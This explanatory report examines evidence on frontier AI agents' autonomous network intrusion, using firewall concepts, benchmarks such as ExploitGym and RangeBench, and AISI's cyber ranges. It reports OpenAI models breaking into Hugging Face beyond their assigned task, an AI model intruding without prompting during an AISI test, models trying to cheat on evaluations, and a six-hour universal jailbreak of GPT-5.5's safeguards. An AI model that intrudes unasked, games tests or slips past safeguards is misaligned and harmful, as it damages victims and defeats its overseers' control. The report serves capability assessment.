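# Can frontier AI models break through firewalls and reach sensitive data? The evidence on autonomous intrusion

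## What firewalls block and what an intrusion involves

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers, usually to copy, alter or lock up their data. For decades, this needed a skilled person at a keyboard. That has begun to change because people can connect frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, to hacking tools and leave them to work alone. In July 2026, a combination of OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and reached its production database, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026). On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests such models, announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had taken over a simulated company network with strong security controls, according to Help Net Security's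 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

"Breaking through a firewall" is too broad a phrase to sum up both events, because it can mean at least four different acts. In most of them, the firewall works as its owner configured it.

### What a firewall does

A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network traffic according to rules. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), a US government handbook, defines firewalls as controlling traffic between networks or machines with "differing security postures", and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still uses this definition. Traffic travels in packets, small units of data that each carry a label. The label shows where the packet comes from, where it is going, and which service on the receiving machine it is meant for. The simplest firewalls check only this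 label and the direction in which the packet crosses the firewall. Most firewalls also keep a table of open connections and drop packets that fit none of them. More advanced firewalls examine the contents and can, for example, block an email with a program attached.

Pellow Tiles, a fictional company, sells bathroom tiles online. It has a web shop, an office and a database of customers' names, addresses and orders. Its firewall follows the "deny by default" policy that Scarfone and Hoffman recommend, which blocks all traffic that no rule expressly permits. Pellow's rules allow traffic from the internet only when customers visit the shop or staff log in from home through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that joins a distant computer to the office.

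Pellow cannot close those two openings, because a shop has to be reachable by its customers. Any organisation that takes email or lets people work from home also needs openings. A strict policy reduces their number, but only disconnection removes them all. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in December 2026. The steps listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* include removing internet access from services that do not need it.

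Pellow also divides its network into zones so that access to one does not give access to the others, which is called segmentation. The web shop sits in a public zone, staff computers in an office zone and the customer database in a data zone, with firewall rules between them. Only the shop's order program and two administrators' computers may contact the database, so an outsider has to get into the public or office zone first and then cross into the data zone. *Layering Network Security Through Segmentation* (2022), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends this design because it limits access to devices and data. March 2024 guidance from the US Department of Defense adds that good internal controls can confine an intrusion to a small part of the network. Traffic between two machines in the same zone may never pass through a firewall, which is one reason CISA (2025) now promotes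 "microsegmentation", the use of smaller, separately monitored groups of machines.

Outbound restrictions limit which outside addresses or services a machine inside the network may contact. Organisations tend to be laxer about outbound traffic because, as Scarfone and Hoffman observe, most of them let their users reach a huge range of outside services. Pellow's office staff can browse almost any website, but its database machine may contact nothing on the internet, which makes it harder to carry stolen data out. Outbound restrictions also matter a great deal for AI testing. An AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine a program or an agent, starts on the inside, so the sandbox depends on outbound restrictions to keep it there.

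Firewalls had weaknesses before AI. Encryption hides the contents of traffic from a firewall, which must then pass or block the traffic without reading it. Staff sometimes set up extra internet connections that bypass the main firewall. Scarfone and Hoffman wrote in 2009 that attacks had moved from the labels on traffic towards its contents, which had made firewalls less effective.

### Four meanings of "breaking through a firewall"

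Taken literally, "breaking through a firewall" means defeating the firewall itself. A firewall runs software, and software has vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code or configuration that let someone do what they should not be able to do. An intruder with an exploit (a program or input that uses such a flaw) for Pellow's firewall could change its rules or use it as a foothold. Such attacks are common. VPNs and other devices at the edge of networks made up 22% of the targets of exploited vulnerabilities in Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, up from 3% a year earlier, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

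People also use the phrase more loosely, to mean abusing a service that the firewall allows. Suppose a visitor sends Pellow's web shop a request that triggers a flaw in the shop's software. The firewall lets the request through because it allows visits to the shop. The intruder has defeated the shop's software rather than the firewall. A firewall that inspects contents might have caught the request, but one that reads only labels could not have.

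An intruder with stolen credentials can get in without breaking a technical barrier. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a system. If an intruder logs in to Pellow's VPN with a clerk's password, the password matches the VPN's records and the connection opens. The failure came earlier, when the clerk lost control of the password or when Pellow decided not to ask for a second proof of identity.

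An intruder can also start inside the network, on an infected laptop or as a disloyal employee. The outer firewall plays no part in this, though the intruder may still have to defeat barriers within the network. Evaluators often test AI models from this position, which they call "assumed compromise", and a reader who sees only the headline will mistake the result for a break-in from the internet. The journalist Vishal Mathur warns of this confusion (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

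Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) traces 31% of breaches to an exploited vulnerability, 16% to phishing (tricking someone into opening a file or giving up a password) and 13% to the abuse of credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this is the first time in the survey's 19 years that stolen credentials have not been the most common route. The 31% covers vulnerabilities of every kind, so it gives little indication of how often the firewall itself fails. Phishing and credential abuse together account for nearly as many breaches, and they give a firewall much less to block.

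### The stages of an intrusion

Getting into a network is only one part of an intrusion. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, the catalogue that most security staff use to describe attacks, lists fourteen kinds of activity, and IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework* explains each as a goal the attacker has at a given time. Six stages are enough to describe an intrusion aimed at Pellow's customer database.

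The intruder begins with reconnaissance, which means learning what systems the target runs and which of them respond to connections from outside. Pellow's outer firewall hides the office computers and the database, but it has to leave the shop and the VPN login visible.

The intruder next tries to gain first access by one of the routes above. They face the outer firewall and, behind its openings, the shop's software or the login check. Even with a foothold on the shop's server, they cannot yet reach the customer records.

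The foothold probably gives the attacker few rights, since a careful administrator lets the shop's software do little beyond showing tiles and taking orders. To gain more rights, which is called privilege escalation, the attacker must get past the server's own system of accounts and permissions. The outer firewall is irrelevant by this point. A firewall program on the server itself may also stop protecting it, because, as Scarfone and Hoffman note, an attacker with administrator rights can disable the program.

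Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. Segmentation limits this movement. The rules around the data zone admit only the order program and the two administrators' computers, so the intruder must either misuse one of those permitted connections or find a flaw in the barrier. The same four meanings apply to this inner barrier.

Inside the data zone, the intruder still has to find the data. Pellow may have dozens of tables and old backups to search. The database also has its own logins, which control what each account can read, so an intruder who reaches the database machine with the wrong account may see nothing of value.

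The last step is exfiltration, which means copying data out of the network without permission. The database machine is not allowed to contact the internet, so the records have to leave through another machine that is. How well outbound restrictions prevent this depends on how strictly Pellow has limited all its other computers.

Active defenders provide protection at every stage of an intrusion. They are people or software that watch a network and respond to attacks as they happen. They may detect odd logins or a sudden flow of data and cut the intruder off. If nobody at Pellow reads the alerts at night, an intruder can keep working until morning.

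Because an intruder must complete all six stages in sequence, skill at one stage does not reliably predict success at the whole intrusion. If an intruder had a 90% chance of passing each stage, and the stages were independent, it would complete all six only about 53% of the time (0.9^6). Allowing one retry at each stage would raise that to about 94%. Real stages are not independent, and a failed attempt may alert a defender, so these figures are only illustrative. They show why persistence matters so much, particularly in a test where nobody is watching for intrusions.

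### Agents, token budgets and safeguards

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. An agent can therefore work through an intrusion stage by stage and try something else when an attempt fails.

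Each turn of the loop uses tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write text. A token budget is the most that an agent may use in one attempt, and testers can raise it by paying for more tokens. The sums are modest. Help Net Security reported a median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's simulated network. A failure on a small budget is weak evidence that a model cannot do a task, since the same model might succeed with more attempts. AISI cautioned that bigger budgets could improve its results.

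Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests. Many also add classifiers, separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. "Safeguards off" means the evaluators tested a model without these refusals and filters. AISI says it does this to "best assess the maximum capability of models". With safeguards on, a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that lacks the skill to do it.

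Results from tests with safeguards off describe a system most people cannot use, and AISI acknowledges that these conditions do not match public versions. A success in such a test shows that the model has the skill. How much of that skill an outsider could get from the public version depends on how well the safeguards hold, which has to be tested separately.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and outcome

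Even with the terms settled, "can AI do this?" runs together four questions that need different evidence.

Capability is whether a model can do something when told to. Most laboratory tests measure only this. AISI said that in its April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, "was explicitly directed and given network access", as quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

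Propensity is whether a model carries out an intrusion without being asked. A capability test cannot measure this, because it instructs the model to break in. The evidence has to come from cases where an agent went beyond what its operators authorised. In August 2026, AISI reported such behaviour "without specific prompting" during one of its own cyber tests. A single case shows that this can happen, but estimating how often also requires the number of comparable runs in which it did not.

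Uplift is how much a model helps a human attacker. Measuring it requires comparing similar people with and without the model, which is harder than testing capabilities, and AISI made no such comparison for its December result. Records of attackers using AI are a poor substitute because they have no comparison group. Verizon found that the median attacker in its data had sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, but most of the AI-assisted malware did things that dozens of known programs already did, and fewer than 2.5% of cases involved rare techniques. AI seems to have saved these attackers labour more than it gave them new abilities, though the records don't show how much labour it saved.

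Outcome means whether this has happened to real victims. Verizon counts as an incident any event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information, and as a breach only an incident in which an unauthorised person is confirmed to have accessed data. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. The events end in autumn 2025, before the models behind the most striking results of 2026 existed, so the shares given earlier for each way in are a baseline without those models.

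The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence about outcome, because the victim was a real company, and about propensity, to the extent that the models went beyond what OpenAI had asked of them. It doesn't measure uplift, because the models had no human attacker to help.

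## Tests of single hacking skills

Most of the evidence on capability comes from small tests, each covering one skill and one target. They are cheap to run and a program can grade them, so evaluators can give the same tasks to many models. They mostly cover the stages from reconnaissance to privilege escalation.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a security puzzle that a player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. Suppose a tester copies Pellow Tiles' web shop onto an isolated machine, leaves one flaw unpatched and puts a long random string in a file that no ordinary visitor can open. The agent receives the machine's address, some tools and an instruction to find the string. A program then compares the agent's answer with the flag. The string is too long to guess in practice, so a match is good evidence that the agent obtained it,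 but doesn't show how. AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat, so some solved tasks may reflect a shortcut rather than the intended skill.

An agent's score can change a lot depending on how many attempts it gets and how testers count them. If an agent solves a task 40% of the time, it scores 40% when testers average its runs, but it has a 78% chance of passing (1 − 0.6^3) when they allow three tries and count any success. The average better measures reliability, while counting any success is closer to the position of an attacker who can fail without anyone noticing.

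Until recently, caps on tokens, time or money mattered little because, as AISI explained in March 2026, many models stopped making progress early and a bigger budget only cost more. But in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in summer 2026, agents solved about 8% of the institute's single-skill tasks only after using 10 million tokens or more.

AISI has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, grading tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the easiest level as suited to someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years in security, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. According to AISI, the best models were at apprentice level in 2023, and none completed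 an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert tasks 73% of the time in April 2026. AISI averaged five runs per task, with up to 50 million tokens per run. It did not state whether the model's safeguards were on.

Going from zero to 73% in a year is very fast, but AISI has the fewest tasks at the expert level. Only eight of the 70 tasks in the subset it uses to compare models over time are at that level, so a few easier or harder tasks could probably have changed the 73% substantially.

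Before these results, the best-known public benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models now do well on many benchmarks of that generation, so such tests no longer reveal much about the strongest models. Evaluators have moved on to larger benchmarks made from flaws in real software, and to simulated networks in which an agent has to link many steps. OpenAI and the security firm Irregular have since tested GPT-6 Astra on even harder targets.

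### Writing exploits for real flaws

If an odd order crashes Pellow's order program, the crash itself is only a nuisance to the company. To turn the flaw into an attack, an intruder needs an exploit that makes the program run the intruder's own commands. Developing one from a crash can take a skilled person a long time.

ExploitGym measures this step. OpenAI's models were attempting this benchmark when the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began. It contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has one attempt of up to two hours to write an exploit that runs code with rights the agent should not have.

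The marking has two parts. The agent must first retrieve a freshly generated flag, stored where only unauthorised code can read it. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run and judges whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58, and the other on 56.

These are the scores that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, with the models' deployment filters off:

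| Model | Flags captured | Solved through the assigned flaw | Of those, solved again with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are about 17% of the benchmark, far below its 73% on AISI's expert puzzles. But the highest possible score is unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. The time limit also lowered Mythos Preview's score. Given six hours per task, it was still solving new tasks late in the run, while Claude Opus 4.6 had stopped improving after about half an hour.

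The gap between the first two columns is the number of flags each model captured without using the flaw it had been set to exploit: 90 for GPT-5.5 and 69 for Mythos Preview. Often the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. Wang and colleagues leave these runs out of the main score so that they can compare models on the same flaw, but a real intruder could use any flaw that worked. In some of these runs, the agent may have remembered the flaw rather than discovered it, since agents can already know about vulnerabilities in older software.

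The last column is the best guide to how the exploits would fare against ordinary, well-configured software. In the main test, the researchers had switched off standard protections, such as placing a program at random locations in memory so that attackers can't easily predict where anything is. They then re-ran the solved tasks with the protections on. GPT-5.5 lost more than four-fifths of its successes. Mythos Preview lost more than two-thirds, but still wrote 45 working exploits against defences that took decades to develop.

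The models' results are not fully comparable, because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions and Anthropic collaborated on its runs. Switching off the filters also did not remove any tendency to refuse that the models had learned in training, and GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the model made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. That is encouraging for the public version, but the researchers used only the default instructions and did not test what a determined user could get past the filters.

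### Three hundred servers with known flaws

An ExploitGym agent starts with a description of the flaw, but an outsider looking at Pellow's network has to find one first. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (June 2026), Luo, Dai and colleagues tested finding and exploiting flaws together. Their paper led to headlines such as Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026).

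The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, chose 30 publicly documented vulnerabilities from 2015 to 2025 that each let an outsider run commands on the affected machine. For each vulnerability, they built ten servers, 300 in all, that ran the vulnerable program alongside decoy programs with no known flaws. Five of the ten servers had one decoy and five had three. The agent received the server's network address and a standard set of security tools, but no hint about which program was vulnerable. It passed if it gained a working command session on the server in any of three tries, each limited to 40 minutes or 40 steps.

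Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, succeeding on 69.3% of the one-decoy servers and 68.7% of the three-decoy servers, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 68.0% and 66.0%. The weakest of the 19 models, Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, scored 12.0% and 10.7%. The extra decoys made little difference to most models' scores, so picking out the vulnerable program does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Among the 14 models that also had a score on LiveBench, a test of general ability, the two scores were closely correlated (0.89 on the one-decoy servers). This kind of hacking skill seems to improve as models become more capable in general, whether or not developers aim for it.

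The test is narrower than its 300 servers suggest, because it used only 30 flaws, each repeated ten times with different neighbours. A model that could exploit one flaw would tend to pass on all ten of its servers. The any-of-three rule also raises the scores, and the agents' tools included ready-made exploits for known flaws. Gemini 3 Pro Preview exploited one vulnerability that became public after its training data ended, because it recognised the program and found the matching exploit in the toolkit. A real attacker could do the same, but this is a different skill from writing an exploit, and regular patching is a good defence against it.

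Luo and colleagues describe their result as a first step because it covers only initial access to one machine. Nobody was defending the servers. The researchers used the commercial models through programming interfaces and do not mention having safeguards turned off, so refusals may have lowered some scores. The newest models tested date from December 2025, so the 69.3% result did not come from the most advanced models available when the paper appeared.

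### Time horizons

Pass rates from different tests are hard to compare because the tasks may differ in difficulty. The time horizon is an attempt at a common scale. It measures how long a task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on the time the task takes skilled humans. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the method for software tasks in 2025.

Evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person. They then run the model on all the tasks and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to its successes and failures. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) sets out, the horizontal scale is the base-2 logarithm of human time, so each step along it is a doubling of task length. The probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

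p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × log₂(H / t)))

H is the 50% horizon, and the slope s sets how sharply the probability of success falls each time t doubles. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero, so the probability is one half.

An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 1 has about a 27% chance of success on a 20-hour task, one doubling beyond its horizon, and about a 73% chance on a 5-hour task. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8 and the exponent is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39 halvings below 10 hours, which is 10 / 2^1.39, or about 3.8 hours. With a gentler slope of 0.5, it would be only about 1.5 hours. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

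The horizon is an average over tasks, so an agent with a 10-hour horizon might solve one 10-hour task every time and another never. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that results on tasks of different lengths cannot establish the common assumption that an agent has some chance of going wrong in each hour of work. Agents may fail at long tasks because errors build up over time, or because the long tasks in the set happen to include harder kinds of work.

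AISI applies the method to its single-skill tasks with an 80% success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the frontier horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the new rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the old one.

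Then Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, says it is "unclear whether this represents a new, faster trend". This was partly because AISI was running out of hard tasks. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved them all every time, even with the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The human times are also rough, since AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

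Other calculations also support a doubling time of about four to six months. AISI's pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that worked with ten security professionals, found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

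In its summer update, AISI found that the growth rate of the time horizon depends on the token budget. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend on a logarithmic scale means the horizon doubles in five-eighths of the time. Frontier models had an 80% horizon of roughly 2 hours with the smaller budget and 14 hours with the larger one.

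Neither number is very solid. AISI's longest task in May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably depends on extending the curve past the data. The two-hour estimate is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same cap, unless failures on shorter tasks pull the curve down. The direction of the trend is clear enough, but an exact horizon for the newest models won't be very reliable until there are longer tasks to test them on. AISI's list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, has no later post with a title about doubling times.

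### From single skills to whole intrusions

A model that solves 73% of expert puzzles will not necessarily complete 73% of the intrusions it attempts. One reason is that the builder of a capture-the-flag task puts a flaw in it, so it always makes sense for an agent to keep looking. All 300 of Luo and colleagues' servers had a way in, too. The shop on Pellow's real network might be fully patched, and an agent could use its whole budget there without finding a way in. ExploitGym is partly an exception among the tests, because its builders don't know whether every flaw in it is exploitable. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early on its tasks after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable.

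The models' training data may also include the answers, since developers train models on text from the web, where people publish solutions to old puzzles. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a problem for ExploitGym, where complete solutions are mostly unavailable, though some of its Linux flaws come from a competition with detailed public write-ups. Luo and colleagues used flaws that had been public for up to ten years. Leaked answers matter less here than in a school exam, because real intruders use published flaws too, but they make it hard to tell how well a model would do against a system that nobody has written about.

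The biggest difference between these tests and a real attack is probably the length of the plan. AISI cautions that even its expert tasks test "specific skills in isolation", whereas a real attack can link dozens of steps across several machines. An agent has to remember what it found on the first machine, work out which password fits the fourth, and notice when an approach is hopeless and go back. A puzzle on a single machine requires much less of this.

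In July 2026, AISI compared two models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on both single-skill tasks and simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on single-skill tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single-skill tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on AISI's main simulated network. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

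The strongest models also do better on single-skill tasks than on whole attacks. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest single-skill tasks every time with the 2.5-million-token cap, and solved the sixth every time without it. On the simulated network, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. The two models had similar, near-perfect results on the single-skill tasks but differed more on the whole attack, although ten attempts each is too few to measure that difference well.

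*Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) cites CAIBench, a collection of security tests for AI agents, as showing that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success from end to end. According to Tech Times, models that scored about 70% on CAIBench's tests of security knowledge scored between 20% and 40% in scenarios with many steps. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because answering questions about security is less like hacking than a capture-the-flag task is.

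Scores on whole intrusions have the opposite weakness. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) describes how an early mistake can stop an agent from reaching a stage where it would have done well. If an agent never finds Pellow's forgotten test server, its failure doesn't show whether it could have exploited that server. Single-skill tests can measure that ability separately.

A model that solves few of ExploitGym's exploit-writing tasks could still do a lot of damage on a network where passwords are easy to find, because an intruder with stolen credentials may not need an exploit.

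## Tests on simulated company networks with a planted route

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Because it contains many machines, it can test the long, linked attacks that single-skill tasks leave out. AISI's first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, each have a planted route, a chain of weaknesses that the builders put there on purpose. If AISI turned Pellow Tiles into a range, it might leave an administrator's password in a file on an office computer and an unpatched program on the next machine along. An agent that reached the customer database would show that it can find and follow such a route, but not how many real companies have one.

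### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network of around 20 machines in four subnets, or separate zones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The agent starts with access to the network but no credentials, so this is an assumed-compromise test and doesn't measure whether the agent can break in from the internet.

The agent's goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-step attack that includes exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

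The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, and AISI counts how many steps each run completes, so a run that fails still gets partial credit. In the largest tests, each run could use up to 100 million tokens, twice the limit on AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks. When the record of a run grew too long for the model to read, the software replaced the older parts with a summary. The software told the agent whether it had completed the task but gave no hints about whether it was taking the right approach.

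In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten runs, becoming the first model to complete the range. GPT-5.5 then reached a similar average. AISI first credited it with finishing two of ten runs, as The Decoder reported, and then with three in a May 2026 post. In the same post, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten. AISI did not say in these posts whether safeguards were on during the range tests.

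McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they compared were still improving with more tokens near the 100-million-token limit. They counted a model as having levelled off if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point to its score, or about a third of a step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score, probably because it lacked the necessary skills. The newer Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score, short of the maximum.

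That last result doesn't fit well with AISI's expectation, in both its April and May posts, that performance would keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. The April post was about the earlier checkpoint, which was still improving at that limit. A bigger token budget alone may not make many of the newer checkpoint's failed runs succeed. Different software around the model might, since AISI used a fairly simple set-up.

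GPT-5.5's result mattered more immediately than Mythos Preview's because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, whereas Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to a small group. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. It also worked in multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure is for specialists working on an earlier version, so it doesn't show how easily an ordinary criminal could have used GPT-5.5 for an attack like The Last Ones.

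### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Such systems are operational technology, the computers and equipment that run physical machinery, as opposed to office information technology (IT). Cooling Tower has only seven steps, but it was harder for the models to finish than The Last Ones.

Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the IT part of the range, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 failed in the same part. In AISI's May results, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished three of ten runs, the first time any model had completed the range.

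The April failure was therefore a poor predictor of the results a few weeks later. It also didn't show that industrial systems are too specialised for AI agents, because neither model got far enough to test that. The May successes are better evidence on that point, though they come from one simulated plant.

### How much ten runs can show

With only ten runs, luck can strongly affect the observed success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, gives the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were 65%. For six successes in ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

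The two intervals overlap heavily, so the rise from three to six is weak evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was better at this range. If the two checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine completions in twenty runs at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case for a real improvement, because the newer checkpoint completed that range after the earlier one had failed to.

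Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, but the confidence interval for zero in ten extends to about 31%, so finishing rates alone can't clearly separate it from the first version of Mythos Preview. The average number of steps completed is more useful here because it includes progress made in failed runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22.

### Why thirty-two steps are not thirty-two coin tosses

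To finish The Last Ones, an agent has to complete all 32 steps in one run. If the steps were independent and each had the same probability of success, p, the probability of finishing would be p^32. A finishing rate of 30% would then require a success rate of about 96.3% per step, and a finishing rate of 60% would require about 98.4%.

On this simple model, cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% doubles the number of complete attacks. A modest gain in reliability can therefore show up as a large jump in the score on a long range. An agent with a 90% success rate at each step would finish only about 3% of its runs.

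But the steps are not independent, and AISI's April figures are weak evidence of this. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the seven failed runs averaged nearly 18. If every step had carried the same independent 3.7% risk of failure, the failed runs would have ended after about 12 steps on average. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but they are consistent with Mythos Preview getting through the early steps fairly reliably and then reaching something harder.

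There are good reasons to expect this. Steps differ in difficulty, and a single discovery can make several later steps easy. At Pellow, an intruder who found an administrator's password would find it much easier to get into every machine that administrator could use. Mistakes also affect later steps, since an agent that wrongly decides a machine is a dead end may never go back to it. All the steps share one token budget, so an agent that uses 60 million tokens on the first zone has fewer left for the others.

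Cooling Tower shows why the number of steps is a bad measure of difficulty. Under the same assumptions, finishing 30% of runs on this seven-step range would require a success rate of only about 84% per step. AISI's steps differ in size between the two ranges, so this lower rate doesn't mean the newer Mythos Preview was less reliable on Cooling Tower than on The Last Ones.

### Depth and network size

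Two ranges are too few to show much about what makes a network difficult for an agent. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds ranges automatically. The researchers, most of them at Peking University, started with 239 working copies of programs with publicly known flaws. Their system linked these into three-layer networks with one vulnerable machine in each layer. An agent could reach the second machine only through the first, and the third only through the second.

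An AI agent with instructions for exploiting each flaw then attacked the candidate networks, and the researchers kept those where it completed the attack chain. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, contains 1,148 ranges, covering 287 attack chains in four network sizes each.

Jiang and colleagues gave each model one attempt per range under each condition, with limits of one hour and 300 turns. In the main test, they told the agent which known flaw was on which machine and supplied any credentials the route required. In the hardest version, they gave the agent only the entry address and the goal. The researchers used the model providers' interfaces and did not report turning safeguards off. They counted refusals as failures.

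| Model | Took first machine | Took all three | All three, about 7 machines visible | All three, about 50 machines visible | All three, given only entry address and goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 60.8% | 50.2% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 46.1% | 36.0% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 40.9% | 30.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 29.0% | 19.2% | 4.5% |

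Models succeed less often deeper in the network. Among runs that compromised the first machine, between 24.5% (Kimi-K3) and 47.0% (GPT-5.6-Luna) failed to compromise all three, depending on the model. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap" between getting a foothold and completing an attack.

The gap is real, but the first machine was the biggest obstacle. For all four models, more runs failed there than on the next two machines combined. If GPT-5.6-Luna had had an independent 44.3% chance of taking each of the three machines, it would have finished about 9% of its runs, but it finished 23.5%. Runs that took the first machine tended to do well on the next two, perhaps because some chains were easier throughout. The experiment can't separate the difficulty of the later flaws from that of keeping track of a longer attack. To do that, researchers would have to start some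 runs with the first machine already taken.

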